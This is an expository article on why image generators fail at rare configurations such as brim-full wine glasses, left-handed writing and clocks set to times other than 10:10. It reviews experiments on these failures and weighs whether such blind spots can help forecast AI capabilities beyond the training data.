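# Using image generators' blind spots to forecast what AI models can do beyond their training data

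## The argument from failed pictures to missing capabilities

An image generator is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Generators draw most everyday subjects convincingly, but many have failed at unusual arrangements of those subjects, such as a wine glass filled to the brim, a clock showing a time other than 10:10, or a person writing with the left hand. Some commentators argue that if a system trained on an enormous number of pictures cannot get from a half-full glass to a full one, AI models probably cannot go far beyond their training data in other fields either. Whether they are right matters for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model's training data may contain most of the parts of such an ability without containing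 an example of the whole.

### The full glass and the missing shade of blue

The wine glass became the best-known case in early 2025, through a video by Alex O'Connor, who makes philosophy videos on YouTube. According to Video Highlight's *Why Can’t ChatGPT Draw a Full Glass of Wine?*, a written summary of the video, O'Connor asked ChatGPT several times for a glass of red wine full to the brim and kept getting glasses that were about half full. Asking for an orange liquid did not help. O'Connor's explanation was that pictures of brim-full wine glasses are probably scarce in the training data. (OpenAI released a new image tool that March, and it could fill the glass, as Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s new image-generation tool is impressive* (2025) reported.)

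O'Connor compared the failure to a puzzle from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which are vivid and direct, and ideas, which are fainter copies. He held that every simple idea, one without distinguishable parts, copies an earlier impression, so nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted one. Complex ideas need not copy an earlier impression, so Hume could picture a New Jerusalem with golden pavements and ruby walls without having seen such a city.

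Hume then raised an exception to his own rule. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one, and someone lays out all the others from deepest to lightest. He will notice a gap. Hume thought most people would agree that the man could supply the missing shade from his own imagination, but he considered the case too unusual to overturn the general rule.

O'Connor tried a version of this on ChatGPT, which generated a gradient of blues, removed one, and recreated it by blending the two neighbouring shades. The result matched, but this is a weak test of Hume's question because removing a shade from one picture does not remove it from the training data. The blending does help explain the wine glass problem. Averaging two neighbouring blues gives the blue between them, but averaging pictures of an empty glass and a full one gives a double image, not a partly full glass. To produce a missing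 level of wine, a system needs some internal quantity that corresponds to the level and can vary while the glass stays the same.

O'Connor suspected that people have an innate capacity for this sort of abstraction and that ChatGPT lacks it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner had already argued for a more generous view of neural networks in *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination* (2021). He describes an older type of generator whose internal coordinates can include a direction corresponding to rotation. Moving along that direction turns an object through poses that may never have occurred in training. Buckner also gave an early text-to-image program Hume's New Jerusalem as a prompt and got a dreamlike but recognizable picture. So networks can learn some quantities as variables. Whether a particular model has learned fill level that way has to be tested, and O'Connor's video cannot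 settle the question for minds or machines in general.

### How captions steer a picture

Developers train text-to-image models on very large collections of captioned pictures. In the widely used diffusion design, the training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Training reduces the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x, t, c)‖², averaged over the whole collection, where ε is the true noise, ε_θ is the model's estimate, x is the noisy picture, t is the amount of noise and c is the caption in numerical form. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Conditioning is the mechanism by which a prompt, or a number, steers the result.

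The averaging suggests one reason for the failures. Captions for watch advertisements rarely need to mention the time, and the hands nearly always stand at 10:10. A model that draws 10:10 regardless of the caption will therefore seldom be wrong on its training pictures. *Configuration* here means the state or arrangement in which a concept appears, such as the time on a clock or the fill level of a glass. Researchers use various names for this. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025), whose prompts include a cup filled to the brim with coffee and a completely full egg carton, uses "object state" for much the same thing. A model's default configuration for a concept is the common one it draws even when the prompt asks for another.

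A blind spot is a repeatable failure to generate a rare configuration of a concept that the model otherwise renders well. A single bad picture does not show that a model has a blind spot, and neither does a tendency to draw every glass badly.

### Three ways of going beyond the data

A model's training support is the set of values and combinations that occur in its training data. For most released models, nobody outside the company knows it. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, chose the support themselves by training small diffusion models from scratch on computer-drawn shapes. Their training circles had whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. Drawing a circle with a radius of 12.5 therefore requires interpolation, which means producing an unseen value between values seen in training, while a radius of 25 requires extrapolation,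 which means producing a value outside the training range. Compositional generalization means producing an unseen combination of parts that each occurred in training, such as a colour and a shape that never appeared together.

Hume gave a similar list in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he reduced the mind's creative power to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what experience supplies. His golden mountain is a new combination of parts. His idea of God, which he derived by augmenting human goodness and wisdom without limit, is extrapolation. The missing shade is interpolation, and it was the only one of the three that he saw as a problem for his theory.

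A request for a full wine glass combines two things that are common in the training data, full vessels and wine glasses. It looks like extrapolation only when compared with pictures of wine glasses alone, because a brim-full one lies above their usual range of levels. As a user pointed out in *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, people usually fill mugs to the top. Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* (2025) describes the data-labelling company's attempts to make Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, draw fuller glasses. One training method produced completely full glasses, but the liquid in them looked more like beer. This fits the idea that the model was combining familiar things, since it seems to have added the drink that usually goes with a full glass, though this was a side observation that the company did not pursue.

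A picture of someone writing left-handed is roughly the mirror image of a very common picture. Flipping a photograph of a right-handed writer puts the arm, hand and pen in the correct positions and leaves only the script backwards. Left hands also appear in countless pictures, holding cups and telephones, so the request can also count as a new combination of "left hand" and "writing". The failure may come partly from the word "left", which in a caption can mean the person's left or the left side of the picture.

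For clocks, the parts can be written down exactly. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) describes a time as two angles measured clockwise from twelve. At h hours and m minutes, the hour hand is at 30 × (h + m/60)° and the minute hand is at (6 × m)°. Ten past ten gives 305° and 60°, and 2:35 gives 77.5° and 210°. Every clock at 35 minutes past any hour has its minute hand at 210°, and every clock at about half past two has its hour hand near 77.5°. Only the pair is rare, assuming the data include a fair number of clocks showing ordinary times. If almost all of them showed 10:10, the separate angles would be rare too. The model must also match each angle to the correct hand. Güzelant and colleagues found that their own system sometimes drew the two correct angles but swapped the hands.

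All three requests are therefore closer to the training data than they first seem. A forecaster could take failure this close to the data as a sign of a severe limit, but could also suspect that something other than distance from the data caused it.

### Why distance is hard to define for text

Some differences between images can be measured. A circle of radius 25 is five pixels outside the range from 5 to 20, and the error in a clock hand's angle or a glass's fill level can be given in degrees or millilitres. Text has no such scale. "The glass is full" and "the glass is not full" differ by one word but describe opposite states, and two paragraphs that share almost no words can give the same instructions. Checking for exact matches does not help either, because almost any passage of a few sentences is a new string of words, even if its content is familiar.

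One could use the model itself to measure how unfamiliar a passage is, for instance by recording how low a probability the model assigns to it. This is nearly circular, because it defines unfamiliar text as text the model predicts poorly, and the aim was to learn in advance what the model will do poorly.

Distance from the training data is harder to measure for an ability than for a sentence. Suppose every step of a procedure appears in the training data, each in a different document, and no document connects them. The distance might be the number of connections the model has to make, or the difficulty of the hardest one, or it might depend on whether the documents hint that the steps belong together. These measures can rank the same two tasks in opposite orders, and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

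### The forecasting argument and its four premises

To get from a failed picture to a forecast about dangerous capabilities, one needs something like the following:

1. The failure happens because the training data lack the configuration.
2. The failure marks how far the model can go beyond its data.
3. That distance carries over to other domains and other kinds of model.
4. The distance stays put for long enough to forecast with.

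People rarely state all four, and the argument fails if any one of them does.

A serious alternative to the missing-data explanation is that the model can draw the configuration but the prompt fails to elicit it. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) requested pictures of three clocks and attached a simple drawing of three dials with the hands in the right places. MAI Image 2.5, a current model, got all three clocks right in none of nine pictures when the prompt gave the times in words, and in all nine with the drawing. In a pilot, a few pictures had the requested times printed on the dial while the hands stayed at 10:10, so the words evidently affected the picture but not the hands. Because the drawing supplies the answer, the result shows that the model can copy hand positions, but not whether it can work them out. Cazzaniga thinks the failure plausibly originates in the training data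 but says the study did not test this.

Güzelant and colleagues blame language, which they consider unreliable for specifying exact quantities. When they fed the hand angles into Stable Diffusion 2.1 as numbers, accuracy rose from under 1% to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks. But they also fine-tuned the model on pictures of clocks covering the full twelve-hour cycle, so the gain cannot be credited to either the numerical input or the new training data alone.

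Rapidata's experiment poses a different problem for the missing-data explanation, because the company added no photographs of full glasses. It showed raters pairs of pictures generated by Stable Diffusion and trained the model to favour the ones they preferred. The raters were humans in one run and GPT-4o in another. Over 12,800 pairs, the glasses became fuller. This suggests that the model already had some of the ability and that ordinary prompting had failed to elicit it. However, the raters' choices did provide information about fullness, and Rapidata sells the kind of human feedback that performed better in its comparison. A cleaner test would train two models from scratch on known datasets that are identical except that only one includes the rare configuration. The method of Sethi and colleagues allows this.

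Even if missing data did cause a failure, researchers can infer little from a single failure about where the boundary lies. To find it, they would have to request configurations at increasing distances from the training data, many times each, and check whether the success rate falls as the distance grows. They would also have to repeat the training, since the same design can learn different things from different random starting points. Informal evidence already counts against a single distance limit for each model. The system in O'Connor's video could put a horse in a swimming pool. Buckner cites a picture by OpenAI's generator DALL-E of a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog, which by any everyday standard is further from a photograph than a full wine glass is. Perhaps models combine familiar things fairly easily but have more trouble changing the state of one familiar thing when it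 has a strong default. If so, the premise needs a separate distance for each kind of change.

Commentators are most casual when they generalize from pictures to other domains. In Liverpool Hope University's *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?* (2025), the computer scientist David Reid treats the half-full glass as a symptom of AI's wider limitations, and GPT-4o's later success as a sign that it grasps abstract concepts such as fullness. Both conclusions rest on one sort of picture. Matched tests would provide better evidence. Researchers would withhold a combination from an image model and a comparable fact from a language model, then see whether designs that do well on one test also do well on the other. One reason to expect a poor match is that a language model can write out intermediate steps, search for missing information and correct a first attempt, while many image generators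 do none of this. For harmful abilities, language models trained without the relevant material provide more direct evidence than any picture.

It is easiest to check whether the limit persists, because anyone can run old prompts on new models. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), Ernest Davis of New York University did so after eight months and found that ChatGPT now failed on only four of the eleven requests it had previously got wrong in three tries. A failure that disappears that quickly cannot support a forecast several years out unless the forecaster also knows how fast such failures tend to disappear. It also matters why the failure disappeared. If a developer adds a few hundred pictures of full wine glasses because a prompt has become famous, the training data covers more, but the model may be no better at going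 beyond it.

### The opposite inference

The same reasoning can alarm people rather than reassure them. If an image generator can combine a radish, a tutu and a dog without training on a picture that contains all three, a language model might combine harmless facts from ordinary textbooks into a harmful ability that no document describes. Removing openly dangerous documents from its training data would then give less protection than one might hope.

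This inference also depends on pictures being a guide to other domains. Someone who dismisses the wine glass because drawing is unlike reasoning about biology cannot then treat the radish as a warning. The inference also requires that the combination was absent from the training data, which outsiders mostly cannot check for released models. Even an unusual combination may be in the data, since people do photograph things like horses in swimming pools. Where the absence is certain, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because it proves that the model can make that particular combination, whereas after a failure another prompt might still have worked.

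The two inferences can start from the same line of products. DALL-E drew the radish in 2021. Its successor DALL-E 3, which ChatGPT used before the new image tool, was poor at drawing full wine glasses, according to Rapidata. A forecaster who generalized from the radish would have expected models to assemble new abilities early, rather than after the long wait suggested by the wine glass.

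## Wine glasses, left hands and clocks in released image generators

The best-known blind spots became famous from very few pictures. O'Connor's wine glass example came from a handful of requests to one chatbot, and the left-handed writer example from not many more. By contrast, researchers have generated and graded thousands of clock images. They have also tried to fix the fault, and those attempts reveal more about its cause than a count of failures does.

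### Left-handed writers

In February 2025, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that an AI app can explain a medical report in simple language. But if someone asks for a picture of a person writing with their left hand, he said, "the app will most likely draw someone writing with their right hand". He blamed the training data. The photography news site PetaPixel ran a quick test, described in *Indian Prime Minister Says AI Can’t Generate Images of Left-Handed People Writing*. DALL-E, inside ChatGPT, produced one right-handed writer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced one strange overhead view of a right hand sketching, and Grok, the chatbot on X, produced four right-handed writers. The Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM reports the same outcome for Meta AI and ChatGPT in *AI Can Reimagine the World*, but does not give the number of attempts.

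PetaPixel concluded that generators will not make pictures of left-handed people, which is more than six pictures can support. About one person in ten is left-handed. A generator that drew left-handers at that rate, whether or not the prompt said "left", would still produce six right-handed writers in a row 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Grok's four pictures are the only repeated trial of a single model, and a model that succeeded on half its attempts would fail four times in a row about 6% of the time. Still, products from four companies all made the same error, so there was probably a real fault in early 2025. The reports don't establish whether success was impossible or merely uncommon, which matters a good deal to a forecaster.

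The cause is also unsettled. PetaPixel searched Google Images and Shutterstock for people writing, found no left-handers, and agreed with Modi about the data. But a page of search results is a poor sample of a training set with billions of pictures, and if one writer in ten is left-handed, photographs of them are more likely to be uncommon than missing. Himanshu Pandey, a digital anthropologist, told BOOM that captions in image datasets often leave out whether a person is left- or right-handed. That would be a different problem from missing pictures, because a model could train on a million pictures of left-handed writers and still not learn what the words "left hand" should change if no caption connects the two.

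Generators have also had trouble with "left" when no hands were involved. In *GENEVAL*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) gave several openly available generators 100 prompts that placed one object above, below, to the left of or to the right of another. The best model got 15% of the pictures right. A model called IF-XL tended to put the first-named object on the left, even though the prompts covered all four directions equally. These are old models, and placing two objects differs from choosing a hand. But a generator that cannot reliably put one object to the left of another may draw the wrong hand for reasons unrelated to the number of left-handers in its data.

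### The clock study

Güzelant and colleagues ran a much larger test on four generators: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. They requested clocks showing each of the 48 quarter-hours on a twelve-hour dial in 20 styles, from a plain black clock to a green marble one in a hotel, which makes 960 pictures per model. A picture counted as correct if both hands were within 6° of the requested position, which is one minute of travel for the minute hand. The generators also received a list of things to avoid, such as missing hands and distorted dials, which should if anything have helped them.

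Three AI models read the time shown in the pictures. Two were general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which the researchers chose for their results on a clock-reading benchmark. Each received one picture at a time, with the same prompt asking for the time. The third, ItsAboutTime, is a smaller network built only to read clocks, and it picks one of the 720 hour-and-minute combinations on a twelve-hour dial. A program then converted each answer into two hand angles and compared them with the requested angles, counting a missing answer as wrong. Because the models name a time and do not measure the hands, a picture with a slightly misplaced hour hand can pass.

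General-purpose models are known to be unreliable at precise geometry, so Güzelant and colleagues also had three people read 140 of the pictures. A hundred of these came from the repaired model described below. Only 40 came from the models that failed, ten from each of the four original generators, and none of those showed the right time. The readers could give a time in only 33% to 80% of cases, depending on the generator, so some of the pictures were just badly drawn clocks and are not evidence of a blind spot.

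All four generators scored between 0% and 0.9% with all three automatic readers. Drawing random times would score about 0.4%, since 3 of the 720 possible times fall within a minute of any target, and always drawing 10:10 would score zero, since no quarter-hour is within a minute of it. The hands were off by about 90° on average, as expected if they were unrelated to the request, because errors spread evenly between 0° and 180° average 90°. So the requested time had no detectable influence on the hands. This is a stronger finding than a low success rate, and it takes hundreds of pictures to establish.

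The default configuration explains part of the result. In a separate count of 1,000 pictures per model, 10:10 was the most common time on the readable clocks from Stable Diffusion 3.5 (33.7%), Flux.1 (26.2%) and Flux.2 (48.0%). It was also the most common for Google's Gemini Nano Banana (47.0%), though that count covered only 100 pictures. Between half and three quarters of each model's readable clocks showed another time. Many of these times were close to ten o'clock, but the models evidently can put the hands elsewhere. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 could not, however, put them where the prompt specified. Flux.2 and Nano Banana were not among the four generators in the accuracy test, so the figure of under 1% does not apply to them. Some newer generators do draw requested times correctly.

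### Repairing the clocks

The repaired version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 had both new clock pictures and numerical input. A control run in the same study helps separate their effects.

For training pictures, Güzelant and colleagues took computer-drawn clocks with known times and used another generator to turn them into realistic photographs with the same hand positions. The resulting 10,406 clocks covered 712 of the 720 possible times. Times around 10:10 were, if anything, scarce, with about 6 pictures per minute position against an average of 14.5. If the original failure came simply from a shortage of clocks at ordinary times, fine-tuning on this set should have helped even with the time written in words. It did not:

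| Stable Diffusion 2.1, same 960 requests | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | ItsAboutTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time stated in the prompt | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Hand positions described in words | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the new clocks, text prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the new clocks, hand angles as numbers | 71.8% | 63.1% | 77.7% |

In the successful version, each angle θ enters as the pair (sin θ, cos θ), so 359° and 1°, which put the hand in almost the same place, get almost the same code. A small network turns the pairs into two artificial words, one for each hand, and these replace ordinary words in the prompt. Only this network and some add-on weights in the picture-making part are trained, while the original model and its text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into numbers, stay unchanged.

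Adding pictures therefore did not help while the request still arrived as text, which puts much of the fault in conditioning. But the researchers changed more than the form of the request. During training, they also restricted each artificial word to the part of the picture that contained its hand, and relaxed the restriction for some examples so that the finished model could work without it. Accuracy fell to about 10% when they left out this spatial guidance, and stayed below 1% when they fed in the angles as plain numbers, without the sine and cosine. If the text-only run had no spatial guidance, the fairer comparison is between its accuracy of under 1% and the roughly 10% that numbers reached without guidance. Most of the remaining gain then came from showing the model where each hand belongs. That is still conditioning, in the sense of getting a request to act on the right part of the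 picture, but it means the improvement did not come simply from replacing words with numbers.

The repair was also somewhat unstable. Three training runs from different random starting points averaged 72.4% on the ItsAboutTime reader, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The results varied largely because some of the resulting models swapped the clock hands more often than others.

The study does not rule out missing pictures as part of the cause. Ruling them out would require supplying numerical angles to a model whose training clocks nearly all showed 10:10, and such a model could not learn what the numbers meant. Varied clocks may well be necessary, though they were not sufficient.

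A second experiment in the study is closer to the wine glass case because it concerns an amount. Güzelant and colleagues asked for a given fraction of a round object, such as 40% of a cookie. The four original generators came within 0.10 of the requested fraction about 20% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. The repaired model did so 89.5% of the time, and 88.8% of the time for kinds of object that were not in the fine-tuning pictures. So at least in this case, a model that learned an amount from some objects could apply it to others.

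One of the remaining failures has a known cause. The researchers coded each request as the sine and cosine of an angle, and these are the same for a whole pizza (360°) and an empty plate (0°). Some requests for a whole pizza therefore produced a thin slice. The fine-tuning set contained whole objects, and ordinary generators often draw a whole pizza when asked for a fraction. An outsider who saw only the slices could easily have concluded that the training data lacked whole pizzas.

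It is unclear how far this carries over to current generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 dates from 2022, and its text encoder is small compared with those in later models. Fine-tuning with text prompts might work much better on a generator with a stronger encoder. Older tests by Ghosh and colleagues offer some support for this. Five successive versions of Stable Diffusion 1, each with more training than the last, scored between 41% and 44%, with no improvement after the second. Version 2.0, which has a larger text encoder, scored 51%. Other things also changed between the versions, so the encoder may not account for all of the improvement.

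### Rare objects from an unchanged model

A model may also be able to draw something it seldom draws in normal use, since each picture depends on the random noise it starts from. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) asked whether better starting noise could improve pictures of rare objects from the same model, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

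The researchers first generated pictures of 1,000 kinds of object and had a separate classifier identify them. The classifier recognized 97.1% of the pictures of objects mentioned more than a million times in the training captions, but only 52.2% of those of objects mentioned fewer than 10,000 times. This puzzled the researchers, since several thousand pictures should be enough to learn what a pay phone looks like. They suggested that almost any starting noise leads to a correct picture of a common object, but only a small region of the possible noise leads to a correct picture of a rare one.

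Their method, SeedSelect, searches for that region. It generates a picture, compares it with a few reference photographs, and adjusts the starting noise to reduce the loss λL_semantic + (1 − λ)L_appearance. L_semantic measures the difference in content, L_appearance the difference in visual detail, and λ was 0.9. The model's weights don't change. Accuracy on the rare objects rose from 52.2% to 76.1%, compared with 61.4% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on reference photographs instead. Human raters also preferred SeedSelect's pictures of rare objects by a wide margin.

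This is good evidence that the unchanged model could draw many things that it failed to draw in normal use, and experiments on small models with known training data have found similar hidden abilities. But the reference photographs do supply information, as the sketched dials did in Cazzaniga's clock test, and most of the work concerns rare objects, not rare arrangements of common ones. The study's closest test of a blind spot involved hands, which Stable Diffusion often deformed. For "a hand holding a pen", raters judged that SeedSelect's picture matched the prompt better in 70% of cases, against 17% for the ordinary picture. Running the same search with a few photographs of left-handed writers would be a simple way to test whether a model can draw them. However, SeedSelect's pictures remained poor for objects with only a few examples in the training data.

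### Systematic searches

Famous failures are a biased sample because people share the ones that are funny or surprising. Several groups have instead chosen a large set of prompts in advance and recorded the results.

Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, sorted user complaints into 27 kinds of failure and wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke each kind. People graded the pictures from five generators. Flux had the highest average score, 51%, and SDXL the lowest, 21%. Scores varied much more within a single model. Flux matched colours to the right objects in 93% of pictures but got only 6.7% right when the prompt reversed a normal relation between things, the category closest to a rare configuration. No other model did better on reversed relations, and two scored zero. With differences this large, a single figure for how far a model can go beyond its data would not mean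 much.

The scores depend heavily on how hard the prompts are. All five models scored 0% on counting, where a sample prompt specifies exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a round plate. On a simpler set, Flux succeeded on 65.5% of prompts for one object and 10.3% of prompts for two. Stanford AIMS Lab's *FineGRAIN (T2I)*, a later release of the benchmark, covers about 17 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Google.

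*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for requests that image generators get wrong. Its program combined 758 things with up to two of 437 attributes at a time and generated 25 pictures for each combination it tested. An AI model that can interpret pictures then chose the best description of each picture from a list. If "dog" failed, the program skipped "jumping dog", so that it recorded the simplest failing request. It found 247,430 failing combinations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 in SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo is the better model, but its total is higher because fewer simple requests failed, so the program went on to test more than twice as many combinations.

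Not all of these hundreds of thousands of combinations are blind spots. A combination counted as failing if the success rate was below 80%, so the total includes requests that the model got right half the time, such as a person bending down. The grading model also disagreed with people on about 15% of attributes, enough to push some borderline cases below the threshold. The individual examples are more informative. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter, and a round cake when asked for an oval one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, but could draw a purple one. Rarity does not obviously explain this difference. Pink may be close enough to the default colour that the model reverts to it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

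Chen and colleagues also compared the failures of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a sample of a million items from its training data. The things it drew badly were rarer on average, but it also failed on some fairly common ones, such as "badminton" and "sensor". They examined things and attributes one at a time, so the comparison gives little information about whether the combinations that failed were missing from the data, which the forecasting argument depends on.

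*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model draws unprompted from what it can draw on request. The study started with 30 everyday objects and 494 attributes. It used 930 plain prompts, such as "A table in a living room", and 14,641 versions that added an attribute, such as metal. An AI model estimated the probability that each picture showed the attribute. The score for metal is its average estimate minus the average for the other materials on the list. A high score on the plain prompt means that metal is a default. A negative score on the explicit prompt means that the generator tended to draw other materials even though the prompt specified metal.

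Many attributes that the generators tended to leave out by default, such as glass tables and military aeroplanes, appeared readily on request. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings from plain prompts and struggled when the prompt specified them. An in-house model at Meta had the same trouble with full refrigerators. A model that draws full refrigerators unasked has evidently learned what they look like, so a lack of training pictures cannot explain the failure, and the likely cause is how the model conditions on the prompt. Comparing default and requested images in this way requires no access to the training data, but it only works for configurations that turn up by default, and a brim-full wine glass probably would not.

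Teotia and colleagues also trained a version of the in-house model on a public dataset and found a correlation of 0.85 between its defaults and the training pictures. The data therefore predict quite well what this model draws when the prompt leaves the matter open, which is different from what it can draw on request. There were exceptions, such as flying birds, which were fairly common in the training pictures but which the model seldom drew from plain prompts.

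The DIMCIM scores come from a grading method called VQAScore. When Hayes and colleagues used it as a pass-or-fail test, its results matched people's judgments on only 57.7% of their difficult pictures. Comparing attributes across many pictures is easier, so the large contrasts are probably sound, but small differences between models are less reliable.

Finally, there is some evidence that generators can draw combinations that may not have been in their training data. For each of their prompts, Ghosh and colleagues retrieved the four closest matches from LAION-5B, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. For one prompt, none of the four showed a dog with a potted plant, yet Stable Diffusion drew the pair correctly. This is weak evidence against the missing-data explanation, because four results from about five billion pictures is a very shallow search, and people must often have photographed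 dogs near potted plants. Retrieval found a correct picture for only 22% of all the two-object prompts, probably more because of the search method than because of gaps in the collection. The results for colour are a little more persuasive. When the prompts gave each of two objects its own randomly chosen colour, retrieval never found a correct picture, while IF-XL drew one 35% of the time. Some of those random combinations were probably odd enough to be absent from the collection.

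### Rival causes and how to separate them

A blind spot in a released model can have several causes at once. Most of the tests below need enough pictures to tell a low success rate from zero. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering the limit to 10% takes about 30 straight failures.

| Possible cause | Test, and the result that would point to this cause |
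|---|---|
| The training pictures lack the configuration. | Train two models from scratch on collections that differ only in whether they include it. Only the model without it fails. |
| The pictures are there, but the captions do not mention the configuration. | Rewrite the captions of the same pictures and retrain. The failure disappears without new pictures. |
| The request does not act on the right part of the picture. | Keep the training pictures the same and supply the request in another form, such as a number. Success rises. Alternatively, use plain prompts: the configuration appears unasked but not on request. |
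| A strong default outweighs the request. | Remove many of the default pictures from training and keep all the rare ones. Success rises. |
| Only a small share of starting noise leads to the configuration. | Generate several hundred pictures, or search over the starting noise, without changing the model. Some pictures succeed. |
| The wording is ambiguous, as "left" can be. | Rephrase the request in several ways. Success depends on the phrasing. |
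| Later tuning, or software that rewrites prompts, has narrowed what the product draws. | Give the original model the exact prompt. It succeeds where the product fails. |
| The model draws the object badly in every arrangement. | Request the default configuration. That fails too, so the fault is not a blind spot. |
| The grader is wrong. | Have people grade a random sample of the pictures. They mark many of the supposed failures as correct. |

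## Experiments and theory where the training data are known

The forecasting argument assumes that a failure marks how far a model can go beyond its data. To test this, several groups have trained small generators entirely on computer-drawn pictures, so that they know exactly what the training data left out. They can also repeat the training from different random starting points, or seeds, which would be very expensive with a commercial model. But most of the pictures show simple shapes on plain backgrounds, and the models are tiny by commercial standards.

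### Single skills in the Visual Generative Lab

Sethi and colleagues' set-up, the Visual Generative Lab, covers size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour. They studied the first four separately, drawing 10,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels for each and training a diffusion model with about 22 million parameters. The model receives the requested value as a number, so a misunderstood word cannot cause a failure. A program then measures each generated picture. For size, a circle's area must closely match the correct one. For position, its centre must be within 2 pixels of the right place. For rotation, an arrow must point within 5° of the requested direction, and for count, the number must be exact.

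Every model scored 100% on the values it had trained on. The table gives accuracy on unseen values, averaged over ten seeds for rotation and three for the rest. The last column shows what a model would score outside the training range if it drew the nearest training value.

| Skill | Training range | Tested outside the range | Accuracy inside the range | Accuracy outside the range | Copying the nearest value |
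|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (radius) | 5 to 20 pixels | 1–4 and 21–30 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% | 7.1% |
| Position | a square 36 pixels wide | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels beyond the square | 97.4% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | the remaining 89 whole degrees | 100% | 68.0% | 11.2% |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles | not applicable | 52.5% | 0% |

The high scores inside the range are weaker evidence of interpolation than they look. Training positions were about 1.2 pixels apart and training angles 1° apart, so a model that copied the nearest one would pass every time. For size, copying would pass only about 70% of the time, so 96.8% does show that the model can draw sizes between those it saw. There is better evidence for rotation from a separate run, in which Sethi and colleagues trained a model on just nine angles, 30° apart. It drew the angles halfway between them with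 an average error of 2.6°, where copying would give 15°. (A similar run with ten angles was off by 10.6°.)

The size models worked slightly outside their training range but failed further out. All three passed at least half the time up to a radius of 24 pixels, four more than the largest in their training data. All three failed from 27 pixels upwards, where the circles started to look square. This limit moved with the training data. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 pixels failed above 18, while one trained on 11 to 26 still succeeded at 32. Because only the data differed, this result supports the missing-data explanation more directly than any test of a released generator.

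The average for rotation hides large differences between seeds. Four of the ten models drew almost every outside angle correctly, and three had average errors of 8° to 15°. The other three failed near 0°, the angle furthest from the training range, where one of them drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows. All ten had the same data and settings, and their average errors inside the training range were between 0.24° and 0.37°, so ordinary testing would not have told them apart. Someone with only one of these models could have concluded either that the design extrapolates rotation perfectly or that it cannot draw an arrow pointing at 0°. Results for count were also erratic, with one of the three models failing on every outside number except zero.

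More data of the same kind did not help. Sethi and colleagues trained more models on up to 80,000 pictures covering the same values, and tested them on a somewhat easier set of values outside the training data. As the number of pictures increased from 10,000 to 80,000, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 80.4% for size and fell from 81.2% to 64.2% for rotation. Neither change was larger than the differences between seeds.

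With a larger model of about 306 million parameters, average accuracy outside the range rose from 52.5% to 72.1% for count and from 29.7% to 42.5% for position, but fell from 51.5% to 44.5% for size and from 68.0% to 62.0% for rotation. Much of this could be luck, because there were only three seeds for each. One of the three large rotation models also failed near 0°.

### New combinations: coverage against volume

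Most of the famous blind spots look more like new combinations than extrapolation, so the Lab's results on pairs of skills are more relevant to them. The clearest of these results come from combining colours and shapes. Sethi and colleagues trained models on some of the 32 possible pairs of four shapes and eight colours, then prompted them for the others. They kept the training set at about 15,000 pictures, so adding pairs left fewer pictures of each. With 8 pairs in training, each shape appeared in two colours on average, and each pair had 1,875 pictures. With 24 pairs, each shape appeared in six colours on average, and each pair had 625 pictures. They repeated this with up to eight shapes and sixteen colours. A picture counted as correct only if both its colour and its shape were right.

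| Average number of colours per shape in training | Grids tested | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 38.4% and 42.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 59.1%, 89.6%, 100% and 100% |
| 6 or more | 6 | 100% in all |

The smallest training set helps explain the low scores. It has eight pairs and eight colours, so each colour occurs on only one shape. If purple occurs only on triangles, the data don't distinguish being purple from being a triangle, and training does little to teach a model to draw a purple circle correctly. The outcome then depends heavily on the seed. As the number of pairs grows, a model that ties colours to shapes fits its training pictures worse.

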